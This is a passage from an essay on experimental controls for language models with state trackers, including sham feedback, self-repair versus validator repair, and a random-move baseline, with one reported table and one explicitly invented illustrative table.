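The timing of the sham message also affects what the comparison measures. If the sham message appears only when the tracker has found an error, its arrival signals that something is wrong, so comparing the sham message with the real one isolates the value of the details. A sham message sent at random moments isolates the effect of the interruption itself. A description of the state from some other problem would test whether the model notices that a correction is false. It could also do harm, as explanations of the wrong puzzle did in chess.

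Ma and colleagues came close to this control in another experiment, where a model filled in missing values in descriptions of railway layouts. They repaired each of 72 first attempts in two ways. In self-repair, the model checked its own work against the rules. In the other, a validator identified the violated rules, located the problems and suggested changes.

| Model | Correct at first | After self-repair | After repair with feedback |
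|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, 72 attempts | 23 | 29 | 51 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, one attempt at each of 24 tasks | 6 | 8 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, one attempt at each of 24 tasks | 18 | 22 | 22 |

Luna clearly did better with the validator's feedback than with self-repair alone, while Terra did equally well with either. Testing Terra without the self-repair condition would have made the validator appear responsible for four extra successes that the model could apparently have reached by itself. Even for Luna, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback messages, because the version with feedback also used a stricter policy for accepting changes.

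The last condition in the table replaces the model with a program that picks at random from the options the tracker permits. The program works best when it picks whole steps, such as moves or values, because random tokens might never form a finished answer. It needs the same limits on length and attempts as the real system.

Invented results for a system that plans block moves illustrate how the conditions relate to each other. Each percentage is the share of problems in which the plan reaches the goal.

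| Condition | Goal reached |
|---|---|
| Bare model | 30% |
| Tracker that only records | 30% |
| State shown | 45% |
| State shown and enforced | 80% |
| Random legal moves | 72% |
| Sham feedback when the tracker finds an error | 50% |
| Real feedback at the same points | 60% |

Showing the model the state adds 15 points to its score, and enforcing the state adds another 35. But a random player with the same tracker reaches 72 percent, so the assisted system is only 8 points better than one with no language model. Real feedback raises the bare model's score by 30 points, of which 20 come from learning that something is wrong and getting another chance, and 10 from the description of the error.
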